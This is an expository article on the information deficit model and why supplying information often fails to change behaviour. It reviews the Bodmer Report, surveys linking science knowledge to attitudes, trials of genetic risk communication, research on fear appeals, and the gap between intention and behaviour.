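# The information deficit model and its failure in risk communication

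## The information deficit model and the steps from information to action

The information deficit model is the assumption that people ignore a hazard, or oppose policies that experts recommend, mainly because they lack information, and that supplying it will change what they do. Some writers call it the knowledge deficit model or the deficit model. British social scientists coined the name in the late 1980s for a view they wanted to attack, and few people have defended it under that name since. Many leaflets, warning labels, school programmes and briefings for politicians are nevertheless based on it, as is the hope that governments and the public would do more about the risks of artificial intelligence if they understood them better.

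The label "information deficit model" covers three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The claim about attitudes is that what people know about a subject shapes how they feel about it, so people who know more science will think better of science. The claim about behaviour is that people will protect themselves once they know of a danger and a remedy. The claim about disagreement is that when the public rejects expert advice, it does so out of ignorance.

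People can know that smoking is dangerous and still smoke. Jane Gregory, in a history of British policy on public understanding of science for the website SciDev.Net, described a Chinese research group that repeated a British knowledge survey in 1993. The respondents knew very well that smoking can cause lung cancer and heart disease, yet they lived in a nation of smokers. Gregory argued that most Chinese people were then rural, poor and likely to die young by Western standards, so they had little cause to worry about the risk from a cheap and sociable pleasure. Gregory also described a case where filling the deficit was useful, in which British publicity about folic acid in pregnancy turned something almost unheard-of into common knowledge. This was a gain in awareness, which does not establish how many women went on to take folic acid.

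### The Bodmer Report and the critics who named the model

Critics usually trace the model to *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), known as the Bodmer Report. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had asked a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer to examine how well the public understood science and how to improve that understanding. The group argued that wider understanding would help national prosperity, public policy and private decisions about matters such as diet, smoking and vaccination. They wanted science lessons for every pupil up to 16 and more science in daily newspapers, and they told scientists that they had a duty to communicate with the public.

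Brigitte Nerlich, who works in science and technology studies, had always assumed that the text by Bodmer's group triggered the whole debate. When she went back to it three decades later, she found no real endorsement of the model, explicit or implicit (*Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich, 2017). Bodmer's group had written that better understanding would improve public decisions, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", but because people who understand an issue tend to decide better than people who don't. They added that understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer". They also treated the link between knowledge and behaviour as an open question, and asked for research into whether people who understand more science use it in their personal decisions.

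Other passages are closer to the model. The group cited American survey data from 1982, in which 49% of the people most interested in and knowledgeable about science wanted more federal money for general research, compared with 25% of the least engaged. They took this sort of gap as a sign that scientists needed to explain how basic research feeds later technology. That inference starts from a correlation and assumes that explanation would change the minds of the less engaged. The science-policy scholar Roger Pielke pointed Nerlich to the paragraph that draws this lesson. On public demands for risk-free medicines and nuclear power, the group allowed for other causes, such as beliefs about the power of large organisations, but put much of the blame on poor knowledge of comparative risks. The report therefore contains the claims about attitudes and disagreement, in a mild and hedged form, but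 not the claim that information is enough to change behaviour.

Critics stated the view more sharply. In 1988 Robin Millar and Brian Wynne cited the report as an example of the conventional approach, but to state the view they quoted J. H. Fremlin, who had attributed public worry about energy to "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation" in a book on the risks of power production. They thought the view rested on a belief that a properly informed public would think better of scientists and fund them more generously. Wynne later wrote in a footnote that he had first used the name "deficit model" in a draft paper for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. Nerlich looked for an empirical study showing that scientists of the time held the view but found none.

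The workshop belonged to a research programme that the Bodmer Report had prompted. John Ziman, a physicist who had sat on Bodmer's committee, presented early results in 1990 and published them as *Public Understanding of Science* (1991). Ziman found the level of public ignorance distressing. British adults averaged about 11 right answers on a quiz of 20 questions, some as simple as whether the earth goes around the sun. Yet Ziman argued that a "simple 'deficit' model" failed to explain many of the projects' findings. Many people who did badly on direct questions about scientific inquiry understood the practical logic of testing a drug very well. People judged an expert's credibility by the interests the expert seemed to serve, and they considered formal science alongside what they knew from their own work, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers whom Wynne studied after the Chernobyl accident did.

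Within a decade this criticism had become official policy. In October 2000 the British science minister and the director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, wrote in their foreword to *Science and the Public* (Office of Science and Technology and Wellcome Trust, 2000) that the deficit model was "less relevant today", and looked forward to an age of "engagement". A House of Lords committee also criticised the model that year.

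### Do people who know more science favour it more?

Surveys can test the claim about attitudes, usually by measuring a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two quantities move together. A correlation of 1 means they rise together in an exact straight-line relation, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

*The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science in Britain* (Evans and Durant, 1995) draws on a national sample of more than 2,000 people. Those who understood more science had somewhat more positive attitudes to it, but the relation was weak, and attitudes to science in general poorly predicted attitudes to particular kinds of research. Better-informed respondents were less favourable to human embryo research, so ignorance can hardly explain opposition to it.

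The result of a single survey may be a fluke, so researchers use meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies of the same question. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, nearly all from between 1989 and 2004. They ran the same calculation on the raw data from each survey, holding age, sex and education constant. The average coefficient, which works much like a correlation, was 0.08. A person whose knowledge is one standard deviation above average would be 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of individuals from the average.

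The average combines results that varied by subject. For general quiz knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14. For general knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food it was about zero, and for attitudes to environmental science it was slightly negative. When the quiz covered biology and genetics, knowledge was again linked to attitudes to modified food, at about 0.07 on the model's coefficients. Knowledge close to the subject therefore mattered more, though still not much. Differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the results. To test the effect of missing studies, Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero. The average fell to 0.05 but remained statistically significant.

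The most recent large test, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), had a consistent result. It used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found a coefficient of 0.158. People with more knowledge were more positive in every country except Morocco. The knowledge measure was crude, with only three questions, one of which asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

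The relation between knowledge and attitudes is real and nearly universal, but small. Treated as a plain correlation, 0.14 means that knowledge is associated with about 2% of the variation in people's attitudes (the square of 0.14). The direction of cause also can't be determined from one-off surveys, since people who already like science may learn more about it. Allum and colleagues deliberately offered no causal explanation.

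More knowledge may also make opinions firmer without making them more favourable. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, noted that attitudes vary more among knowledgeable people than among the rest, and that attitudes based on knowledge are more resistant to change, whether they are favourable or hostile. Studies reviewed by Sturgis and colleagues found that the overall positive relation between knowledge and attitudes disappears or reverses in some political or religious groups, with political division over climate change the familiar example. These findings count heavily against the idea that disagreement with experts comes simply from ignorance.

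Surveys that show only a weak relation between textbook knowledge and pro-science attitudes have little bearing on whether a warning changes behaviour. Knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms is very different from knowing that one's own well is contaminated, and approving of science is not a protective action. Besley and Yeo (2026) make this point about their own field in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*. They argue that well-designed messages about risks and benefits, what other people do, one's own ability to act and who deserves trust can change beliefs and feelings, even when the communication runs one way, and that such changes often go together with changes in behaviour. If they are right, "the deficit model has failed" is too general a verdict, and it is more useful to ask which information, given to whom, changes what.

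### Why the assumption survives

The model has persisted despite long-standing criticism from social scientists. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) proposed four reasons for this in *The lure of rationality*. First, scientists learn to change their minds when the data change, and they expect others to do the same. Second, few science degrees include training in communication. Third, many scientists think of "the public" as a group that doesn't include them. Fourth, the model appeals to policymakers because raising everybody's knowledge is simpler than dealing with the many other things that shape attitudes.

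Some of this rests on argument alone, but Simis and colleagues also surveyed scientists at a large American research university. Those with a better opinion of the social sciences were less likely to hold the deficit view of how the public forms attitudes to nanotechnology. This is a correlation from one campus on one issue. Simis and colleagues also pointed out that the obvious remedy, making scientists take social science courses, is itself deficit thinking because it assumes that exposure will change how they communicate.

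The paper *In science communication, why does the idea of the public deficit always return?* attributes the idea's return mainly to the special authority people grant scientific knowledge. If science is the only knowledge that counts, anyone who disagrees with it must be deficient in some way. An essay in *Boston Review* observed that the model also offers a simple cause for public distrust and a cure that demands relatively little of scientific and political institutions. Bodmer's group was frank about funding too, saying that a public that hears nothing about the research it pays for is unlikely to object when the funding falls.

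In *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, Trench argued that one-way communication survived in practice under the new vocabulary of "dialogue" adopted after 2000. In Britain's 2003 national debate on genetically modified crops, for example, the public was far from convinced of the benefits, contrary to the government's hopes. Bauer and colleagues recounted that one response was to conclude that dialogue should continue until people had the "right" attitude.

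A more respectable reason is that the assumption is sometimes correct. Readers commenting on Nerlich's essay brought up the weather forecast. Most people don't understand meteorology, but they check the forecast in the morning and take an umbrella. Doing so takes little effort, and by evening they can see whether the forecaster was right.

### From a warning to an action

For most hazards, people must go through several steps before they act on a warning. Suppose a notice tells households to boil their tap water because bacteria have got into the supply. Someone in the house has to see the notice (exposure) and understand what to do, for instance that running the water through a filter jug isn't enough (comprehension). They have to accept that the water is contaminated, which may depend on their opinion of the water company (belief). They then judge how likely illness is and how bad it would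 be, and may worry about it (risk appraisal). A healthy adult may accept that the water is contaminated but see little risk. To form an intention, people usually also need to believe that boiling works and that they can do it (efficacy belief). The final step is behaviour, which here means boiling the water every time until the company says it is safe.

People do not always go through these steps in order. Some will boil their water because their neighbours do, without reading anything. The steps are most useful as a list of places where a warning can fail, and the losses at each step compound. The example below uses invented figures and merges some of the steps.

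| Stage | Share who get through (invented) | People left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the warning | 80% | 800 |
| Revise their belief | 50% of readers | 400 |
| Form an intention | 40% of those who revised their belief | 160 |
| Act | 50% of those who formed an intention | 80 |

Only 8% of people act, although no single stage fails badly. An evaluator who measured only as far as belief would report that the warning had reached and persuaded 40%. Getting everyone to read it would raise the share who act only to 10%, even if the extra readers responded as the first 800 did. Doubling the share who form an intention, from 40% to 80%, would raise it to 16%.

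Even the count of 80 people at the end may overstate the warning's effect, since some of them might have boiled their water anyway. If 50 in every 1,000 would have done so without a notice, the notice accounts for only 30. Measuring this requires a comparison group, and the most convincing kind comes from a field experiment, which is a randomised trial in the setting where people make the real decision. Researchers randomly choose which households receive the notice, then count how many in each group boil their water. The choice has to be random because people who seek out warnings already differ from people who don't.

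For something measured on a scale, such as worry, many researchers express the difference between the two groups as a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. If informed households average 5.4 on a worry scale and uninformed households average 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, the average informed person scores higher than about 58% of the uninformed.

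The odds ratio is the common measure for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds are the number of people who act divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the informed group divided by the odds in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. When a behaviour is common, the odds ratio can make an effect look larger than it is. For example, if half of the informed households boil their water and a fifth of the others do, the odds are 1 and 0.25 and the odds ratio is 4, but the share who boil is only two and a half times as large.

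People can also respond to a hazard through government. A resident who reads the notice may decide that the authorities should make the company replace its old pipes. This policy preference protects nobody unless the resident votes, complains or campaigns on it, and enough others do the same for an official to notice. The official then faces similar steps, from reading the briefing to believing it to intending to act, along with budgets, legal limits and rival demands, and someone has to enforce whatever the official decides. Bodmer's group had this route in mind when they wrote that the place of science in policy depends on what both the decision-makers and the public understand. More steps can fail on this route than when a resident boils water at home. But in the invented example, 920 of the 1,000 people are still drinking unboiled water after the notice, and new pipes would protect all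 of them, including the 200 who never read it.

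## DNA test results and fear messages

A DNA test result gives one person a numerical estimate of their risk of a particular disease, often with advice on how to lower it, whereas a boil-water notice is the same for every household. If the deficit model is right, information this personal and precise should change what people do. Testing companies and advocates of personalised medicine expected that it would.

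Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, set out three rival predictions from earlier research. The first was that genetic results would motivate people more than other risk information does, because DNA is so personal. The second was that genetic results would make people fatalistic. People tend to think of genetic diseases as beyond their control, so a bad result might convince them that dieting or quitting smoking is pointless. The third was that genetic results would change behaviour very little, since earlier reviews had found that people's sense of their own risk has at most a small influence on what they do.

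To test these predictions, Hollands and colleagues screened 10,515 abstracts and found 18 controlled trials in which some adults received a personal risk estimate based on their DNA and others did not. They excluded diseases such as Huntington's, where nothing a person does will lower the risk. The table gives their pooled results for the behaviours that more than one trial measured. Odds ratios above 1 and standardised differences (d) above 0 favour the people who received DNA results. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

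| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | d 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| More physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | d −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.08 |
| Drinking less alcohol | 3 | 239 | d 0.07 | −0.20 to 0.35 |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | d −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.11 |

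Smokers who learned their genetic risk were, if anything, slightly less likely to quit, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. The interval for physical activity includes only small effects. A benefit is most likely for diet, but even there the average person who received a DNA result did better than only about 55% of the comparison group.

These results fit the prediction of little effect. They also count against fatalism, the idea that bad news makes people give up. If it did, people who learned that they carried a risky gene variant should have behaved worse than those who learned that they didn't. Hollands and colleagues found no clear difference in five of six such comparisons. The exception was a trial with people who had a family history of Alzheimer's disease, where carriers of the risky variant had 2.6 times the odds of reporting that they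 used medication to lower their risk. That result may be due to chance, or it may reflect that taking a pill is easier than taking up running.

There is some laboratory evidence for fatalism. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 162 Canadian undergraduates read a newspaper article and were then offered cookies. Those whose article blamed obesity on genes ate 52 grams on average, compared with 33 grams for those who read about psychological and social causes and 37 grams for those whose article didn't mention body weight. But none of these students had received a test result, and the researchers measured only a single snack. Li and colleagues also reviewed 13 randomised studies of genetic risk for obesity, diabetes and heart disease, some with real tests and some with imaginary ones, and found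 no consistent effect on motivation or diet in either direction.

### Inside one trial

One of the 18 trials shows where the steps from information to action broke down. Godino, van Sluijs and colleagues (2016) recruited 569 healthy middle-aged adults in Cambridgeshire for *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*. The participants had already given blood for a study of diabetes. Everyone received written advice, which explained that type 2 diabetes is preventable and encouraged exercise, a good diet and a healthy weight. A computer-generated list assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group got only the advice, the genetic group also got an estimate of their lifetime risk based on 23 gene variants, and the third group got the advice and an estimate based on ordinary facts such as age, weight, smoking and family history.

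The researchers presented each estimate carefully, with a percentage, a verbal label such as "above average", and a visual scale comparing the person with others of the same age and sex. Eight weeks later, the participants wore a combined heart-rate and movement monitor for six days and nights, so the main result didn't depend on self-reported exercise.

The genetic group was more active than the control group by the equivalent of about five minutes' walking a day, which Godino and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. They had designed the trial to detect a difference of 20 to 25 minutes, and the confidence interval for the genetic group excluded one that large. The group given ordinary risk estimates did no better. Women in the genetic group became somewhat more active than women in the control group, but the researchers checked many subgroups, which often turns up a difference by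 chance.

The early steps seem to have worked. Of the people who received an estimate, 93% thought it fairly or very accurate, 90% kept it and 64% discussed it with someone. But before the trial, participants had rated their risk of diabetes at about 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the genetic estimates averaged 18% and the ordinary ones 24%. After people saw their estimates, their ratings fell to about 33, compared with 41 in the control group. Intentions to exercise or eat better were no different. The estimates corrected a real misunderstanding, but participants had been too concerned, and accurate information lowers risk appraisal in people who overestimate a danger.

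### How solid is the null result?

Hollands and colleagues judged only four of the 18 trials to be at low risk of bias, and rated the evidence as low quality for every behaviour except attendance at screening or support programmes. Many trials were too small to detect a modest effect, and most relied on people's own reports. In 10 of the 18, the groups differed in more than the DNA result. For example, one trial that found a medium-sized effect on smoking had also given the DNA group telephone counselling.

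Another limit is that the comparison groups in six trials received a different kind of risk estimate. *Effect of communicating DNA based risk assessments for Crohn's disease* (2012) reports one of these trials, with 497 smokers who had a parent, sibling or child with Crohn's, a bowel disease that smoking makes more likely. Both groups received a personal risk assessment and advice on quitting, and only the genetic part differed. A trial like this can show what DNA adds to a warning, but not whether the warning itself works. This limit doesn't account for the overall result, however, because the other 12 trials, including four of the six on smoking, compared DNA results with no risk estimate.

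The null result may also be specific to common diseases and daily habits. Hollands and colleagues note that in non-randomised studies of families with breast, ovarian or bowel cancer, people who learned they carried a dangerous mutation were more likely to go for screening or have preventive surgery. These mutations can greatly raise risk, and the remedy is a medical procedure. However, people who choose genetic testing may already be inclined to act, and the one large randomised trial on bowel cancer screening, which used common gene variants, found no effect.

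Since then researchers have turned to polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score* (Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomised 3,177 Finnish adults to two versions of an online report on their ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes and heart disease. One version used traditional factors such as weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. The other added polygenic scores built from nearly seven million variants for each disease. About 80 days later, the groups hardly differed in exercise (d = 0.03), alcohol (d = 0.07) or fruit and vegetables (d < 0.01). Nine per cent of those given polygenic scores had gone for a medical examination or treatment because of their report, compared with 8.5% of the others.

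Dropout was severe in this trial, with 62% of participants missing from the lifestyle survey and 87% from the question about medical visits. Both groups also had a traditional risk estimate, so the trial again measured only the effect of adding genetic information. Halmesvaara and colleagues note, however, that most randomised trials of polygenic scores have had null or mixed results despite using different methods. *Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study* describes a Japanese trial that may provide a cleaner comparison. The researchers randomly chose which of about 2,080 workers would receive a polygenic report on their stroke risk, but they have yet to publish results on what the workers did.

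According to *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease*, a healthy lifestyle is associated with about half the relative risk of heart disease at every level of genetic risk, and the absolute benefit is largest for people at the highest genetic risk. This evidence is observational, but it suggests that the trial participants who changed nothing could have benefited from changing.

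### When a message does raise risk appraisal

The Cambridgeshire estimates lowered people's sense of risk, so that trial can't show what happens when a message alarms them. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014) pooled experiments on this question in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* Their definition of risk appraisal included emotions people expect to feel later, such as regret. Raising risk appraisal had an average effect of d = 0.31 on intentions (217 tests) and d = 0.23 on behaviour (93 tests).

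The effect on behaviour is small but real, and it is evidence that risk appraisal causes behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

However, this figure overstates the average effect of sending people a warning, because Sheeran and colleagues counted only experiments in which the treatment had produced a statistically significant rise in risk appraisal. That was the right rule for their question, but it excludes warnings that failed to raise risk appraisal. If ten equally large experiments each tested a different leaflet, and five leaflets raised risk appraisal and changed behaviour by d = 0.23 while the other five did neither, the average effect would be about 0.12. A reviewer following this rule would count only the first five and report 0.23. The rule would also have excluded the Cambridgeshire trial, where perceived risk went down.

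In a small experiment, the treated group may also contain more worriers by chance, which makes a significant rise in risk appraisal more likely. If worriers are also more inclined to protect themselves, this imbalance inflates the apparent effect on behaviour too.

### Threat and efficacy

Psychologists have long suspected that fear helps people only when they can see a way to avoid the danger. In protection motivation theory, which Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, a person faced with a warning judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to happen to them. They also judge whether they can cope with it, which depends on whether the recommended action works (response efficacy), whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy) and what drawbacks it has. People protect themselves when the threat seems serious and the remedy seems effective and manageable. *Risk accuracy of type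 2 diabetes in middle aged adults*, a later analysis of the Cambridgeshire data, describes the researchers' materials as grounded in this theory.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, also explains what happens when coping looks hopeless. People first judge the threat, and if it seems trivial they lose interest. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger, which Witte called danger control. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the risk or rejecting the message, which Witte called fear control. For example, a smoker who has failed to quit five times may respond to a photograph of a diseased lung by turning the packet over.

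The strong version of this claim is that frightening people with a message that doesn't convince them they can protect themselves leaves them less protected than saying nothing. The weak version is that such a message works less well than one that does convince them.

Sheeran and colleagues found support for at least the weak version. When experiments raised risk appraisal, response efficacy and self-efficacy together, the effects grew to d = 0.98 on intentions and 0.45 on behaviour. The effect on intentions is very large, but Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, list only seven comparisons behind it.

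There is much more evidence on fear appeals, which are messages designed to frighten people into following a recommendation. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average effect of d = 0.29 on a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that didn't. Because 0.21 is still clearly positive, they concluded that fear appeals work better with an efficacy statement but don't require one. They found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found no gain from making a moderately frightening message more frightening, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

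Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination (d = 0.43), as when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising (d = 0.21). This may help to explain the results of the DNA trials, most of which were about diet, exercise and smoking. Tannenbaum and colleagues caution that the two kinds of message may differ in other ways, because experimenters were not randomly assigned to use one or the other.

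Their rejection of the strong version is also less decisive than it looks. They recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, not whether the audience had an efficacy belief, and most people already know that seat belts work. The samples had an average age of 23, and about four-fifths of them answered on the same day they saw the message. Findings about whether frightened students intend to floss may not apply to a middle-aged smoker who has given up on quitting.

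Peters, Ruiter and Kok argued in 2013 that frightening people is a poor strategy when the audience lacks efficacy beliefs. Bigsby and Albarracín report that, in that analysis, fear appeals had a non-significant effect on behaviour (d = 0.11, eight comparisons) and worked better when efficacy was high than when it was low (a difference of d = 0.31, six comparisons). The confidence interval around 0.11, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about −0.07 to 0.29, so it includes both zero and the 0.23 that Sheeran and colleagues found. The two sides disagree more in their advice than in their data, and few studies measure behaviour, the outcome that would settle the dispute. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a recent review of 54 papers, included only one that measured whether people got vaccinated, and that paper found no difference.

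Bigsby and Albarracín then asked which kind of efficacy information matters. They pooled 158 comparisons of intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes. Tannenbaum's team, which included Albarracín, had already used many of these comparisons. Fear appeals with a statement that the remedy works had an effect of d = 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those without one. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). Even messages that called the recommended action difficult did not clearly backfire, although only ten comparisons tested them.

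This seems to conflict with the finding by Sheeran and colleagues that effects were largest when self-efficacy rose too. But Bigsby and Albarracín classified what messages contained, while Sheeran and colleagues counted experiments in which people's beliefs had changed. The written advice in the Cambridgeshire trial shows how much a message's content can differ from its effect on beliefs. After reading it, participants in all three groups were more convinced that physical activity prevents diabetes, with average ratings rising from about 3.9 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Their confidence that they could be more active stayed at about 3.9.

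## From intention to behaviour in health psychology

Many experiments on warnings end with a questionnaire. Asking people who have just read a leaflet whether they intend to exercise more takes less than a minute, but finding out whether they do takes weeks of follow-up. How useful their answers are depends on the intention–behaviour gap, the shortfall between what people say they will do and what they later do.

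For a long time the gap between intention and behaviour looked manageable. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour, which is large by the standards of psychology. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that intention predicts behaviour better than attitudes, perceived risk or personality do. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 participants.

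### Correlations and experiments

People's routines produce part of the correlation between intention and behaviour, so a campaign may have to change more than what people intend. Someone who has run every Sunday for ten years intends to run next Sunday, and does, but the habit explains both the intention and the run. Conner and Norman (2025) calculated an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*. In the 239 studies that took account of past behaviour, it was 0.22.

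The correlation also covers the full range of people, from those with no interest in exercise to those who would never miss a session, but a leaflet moves a person only a short way along that range. An intention that a leaflet has just prompted may also be weaker than one a person has held for years.

Experiments avoid the problem of routines because researchers assign the treatment at random. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 such experiments in which the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions and the researchers then compared behaviour. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

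If the scores follow a bell curve, about 75% of the treated people scored above the comparison group's median for intention, but only about 64% scored above its median for behaviour. By definition, 50% of the comparison group scored above each median. Prestwich (2015) concluded from this that people's intentions control their behaviour less than the correlational studies had suggested.

If Sheeran's correlation of 0.53 measured pure cause and effect, raising intentions by 0.66 should raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35, which is almost exactly what the experiments found. This match doesn't show that the correlation is purely causal, because the treatments did more than change intentions. In 15 experiments where the treatment had failed to change intentions significantly, Webb and Sheeran found an average change of 0.07 in intentions but 0.20 in behaviour.

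Something other than intention must have affected behaviour in those 15 experiments. Conner and Norman suggest that treatments may also raise self-efficacy. If the 47 successful treatments had similar side effects, part of their 0.36 effect on behaviour didn't come from intentions either. Those treatments changed intention by 0.59 more than the other 15 did, and behaviour by 0.16 more, a ratio of about 0.27, or half of what the correlation implies. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways. Intention still looks like one of the causes, since the treatments in Webb and Sheeran's experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects.

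The 0.66 overstates how much interventions typically change intentions, because Webb and Sheeran counted only treatments that had succeeded in changing them. Sheeran and colleagues later used the same kind of rule for risk appraisal. Steinmetz and colleagues (2016) pooled 70 interventions designed to change intentions, whether or not they had succeeded, and according to Conner and Norman the average change was 0.34.

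### Exercise, diet and the effect of information

Two later reviews appear to disagree about how much behaviour changes when intention changes. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) pooled 11 experiments on physical activity and concluded that meaningful changes in intention led to trivial changes in behaviour. McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, pooled 29 interventions and got results much closer to those of Webb and Sheeran.

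| Review | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, treatments that changed intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Webb and Sheeran, treatments that did not | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, all interventions | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| McDermott and colleagues, physical activity | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| McDermott and colleagues, healthy eating | 0.79 | 0.59 |

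Much of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from diet. When McDermott and colleagues separated diet from physical activity, the effect on physical activity was 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.42, which just includes Rhodes and Dickau's estimate. Both reviews point to a small effect on exercise. The effect on diet seems larger, although it was only 0.12 in the DNA trials, which used risk estimates to try to change what people ate.

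McDermott and colleagues also recorded which techniques each intervention used. The only technique with a significant positive association with intentions was general information about the consequences of a behaviour, such as the link between exercise and health. Interventions that included it had an effect of 0.85 on intentions, compared with 0.54 for the rest. The effects on behaviour were 0.40 with the information and 0.42 without it. An evaluator who measured only intentions would have picked information as the best technique, even though it showed no benefit for behaviour.

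This evidence has weaknesses. Only 11 of the 34 comparisons included the information, and it was not randomly assigned, so the interventions with it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most participants also already had strong intentions, and information might do more for people who have never thought about exercise.

Some information does change behaviour. Conner and Norman describe an experiment in which Hillhouse and colleagues (2008) gave a booklet about indoor tanning to a randomly chosen half of a group of female students who used tanning beds. A month later, these students had a less favourable view of tanning than the others, and six months later they were tanning less often. The change in attitude statistically accounted for the change in behaviour. In a 2018 British experiment, new students who received messages about binge drinking before arriving at university drank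 less over their first six months there. The booklet and the messages both drew on psychological theories of how people decide, and each presented arguments about one specific behaviour.

Raising self-efficacy may change health behaviour more than changing attitudes does. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016) pooled 204 experimental tests in which a treatment had changed attitudes, norms (people's sense of what others do or approve of) or self-efficacy. Raising self-efficacy had an effect size of 0.47 on behaviour, compared with 0.38 for changing attitudes and 0.36 for changing norms.

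### How many intenders fail to act?

An average effect size doesn't show how many people fail to act on their intentions, so Sheeran sorted people into four groups by whether they had intended to act and whether they did. Most of the gap came from people who intended to act but didn't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". Few people start exercising without having intended to. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013) applied the same scheme to physical activity and found that 46% of those who intended to be active failed to follow through. Feil and colleagues have since updated that analysis.

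The 46% is a failure rate, which is different from the share of variance that intentions leave unexplained. Some writers confuse the two and put the gap at more than 70%, because intentions account for 23% to 28% of the variance in physical activity. But variance can go unexplained even when everyone acts on their intentions. Suppose everyone in a study intends to walk for at least half an hour a day, and some walk for 30 minutes and others for 90. They have all done what they intended, but their intentions explain none of the differences between them.

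Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, argue that both figures rest on poor measurement. Researchers often ask a vague question about the future, such as whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, and then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. This mismatch adds error, which makes intentions seem to influence behaviour less than they do. Intentions also change over time. In one study that questioned people repeatedly, about half of the variation in intentions to be active was within the same person over time, and in another the figure for daily intentions was 71%. Someone who intends to exercise in January but doesn't in March may have dropped the intention in between, and researchers can't distinguish this from a failure of willpower using a survey with only two measurements.

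Jekauc and colleagues would rather ask people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to a fitness class that Friday, and then record who attends. Such studies would probably find a smaller gap between intention and behaviour, because the last answer comes just before the class. That would be little help to people running health campaigns, though, because an intention no longer protects anyone once it has faded.

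The stability of an intention is also the best-supported predictor of whether people act on it. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with unstable ones. In a review of exercise research, stability made a significant difference in 10 of 13 tests. Certainty and anticipated regret seem to matter largely because they keep an intention stable.

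People are also less likely to do what they intend when it takes more time, skill or help from others. Competing goals can interfere too, and the effect was significant in six of nine tests for exercise. In several studies, people living in deprived circumstances were less likely to carry out their intentions. Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal may be harder for them because they have fewer resources and opportunities. Yang and colleagues likewise found that socioeconomic status affects how closely exercise follows intention. They criticise earlier work, including that of Feil and colleagues, for concentrating on individual psychology and neglecting factors such as local facilities. A campaign that raised intentions equally in rich and poor districts might therefore change behaviour more in the rich ones.

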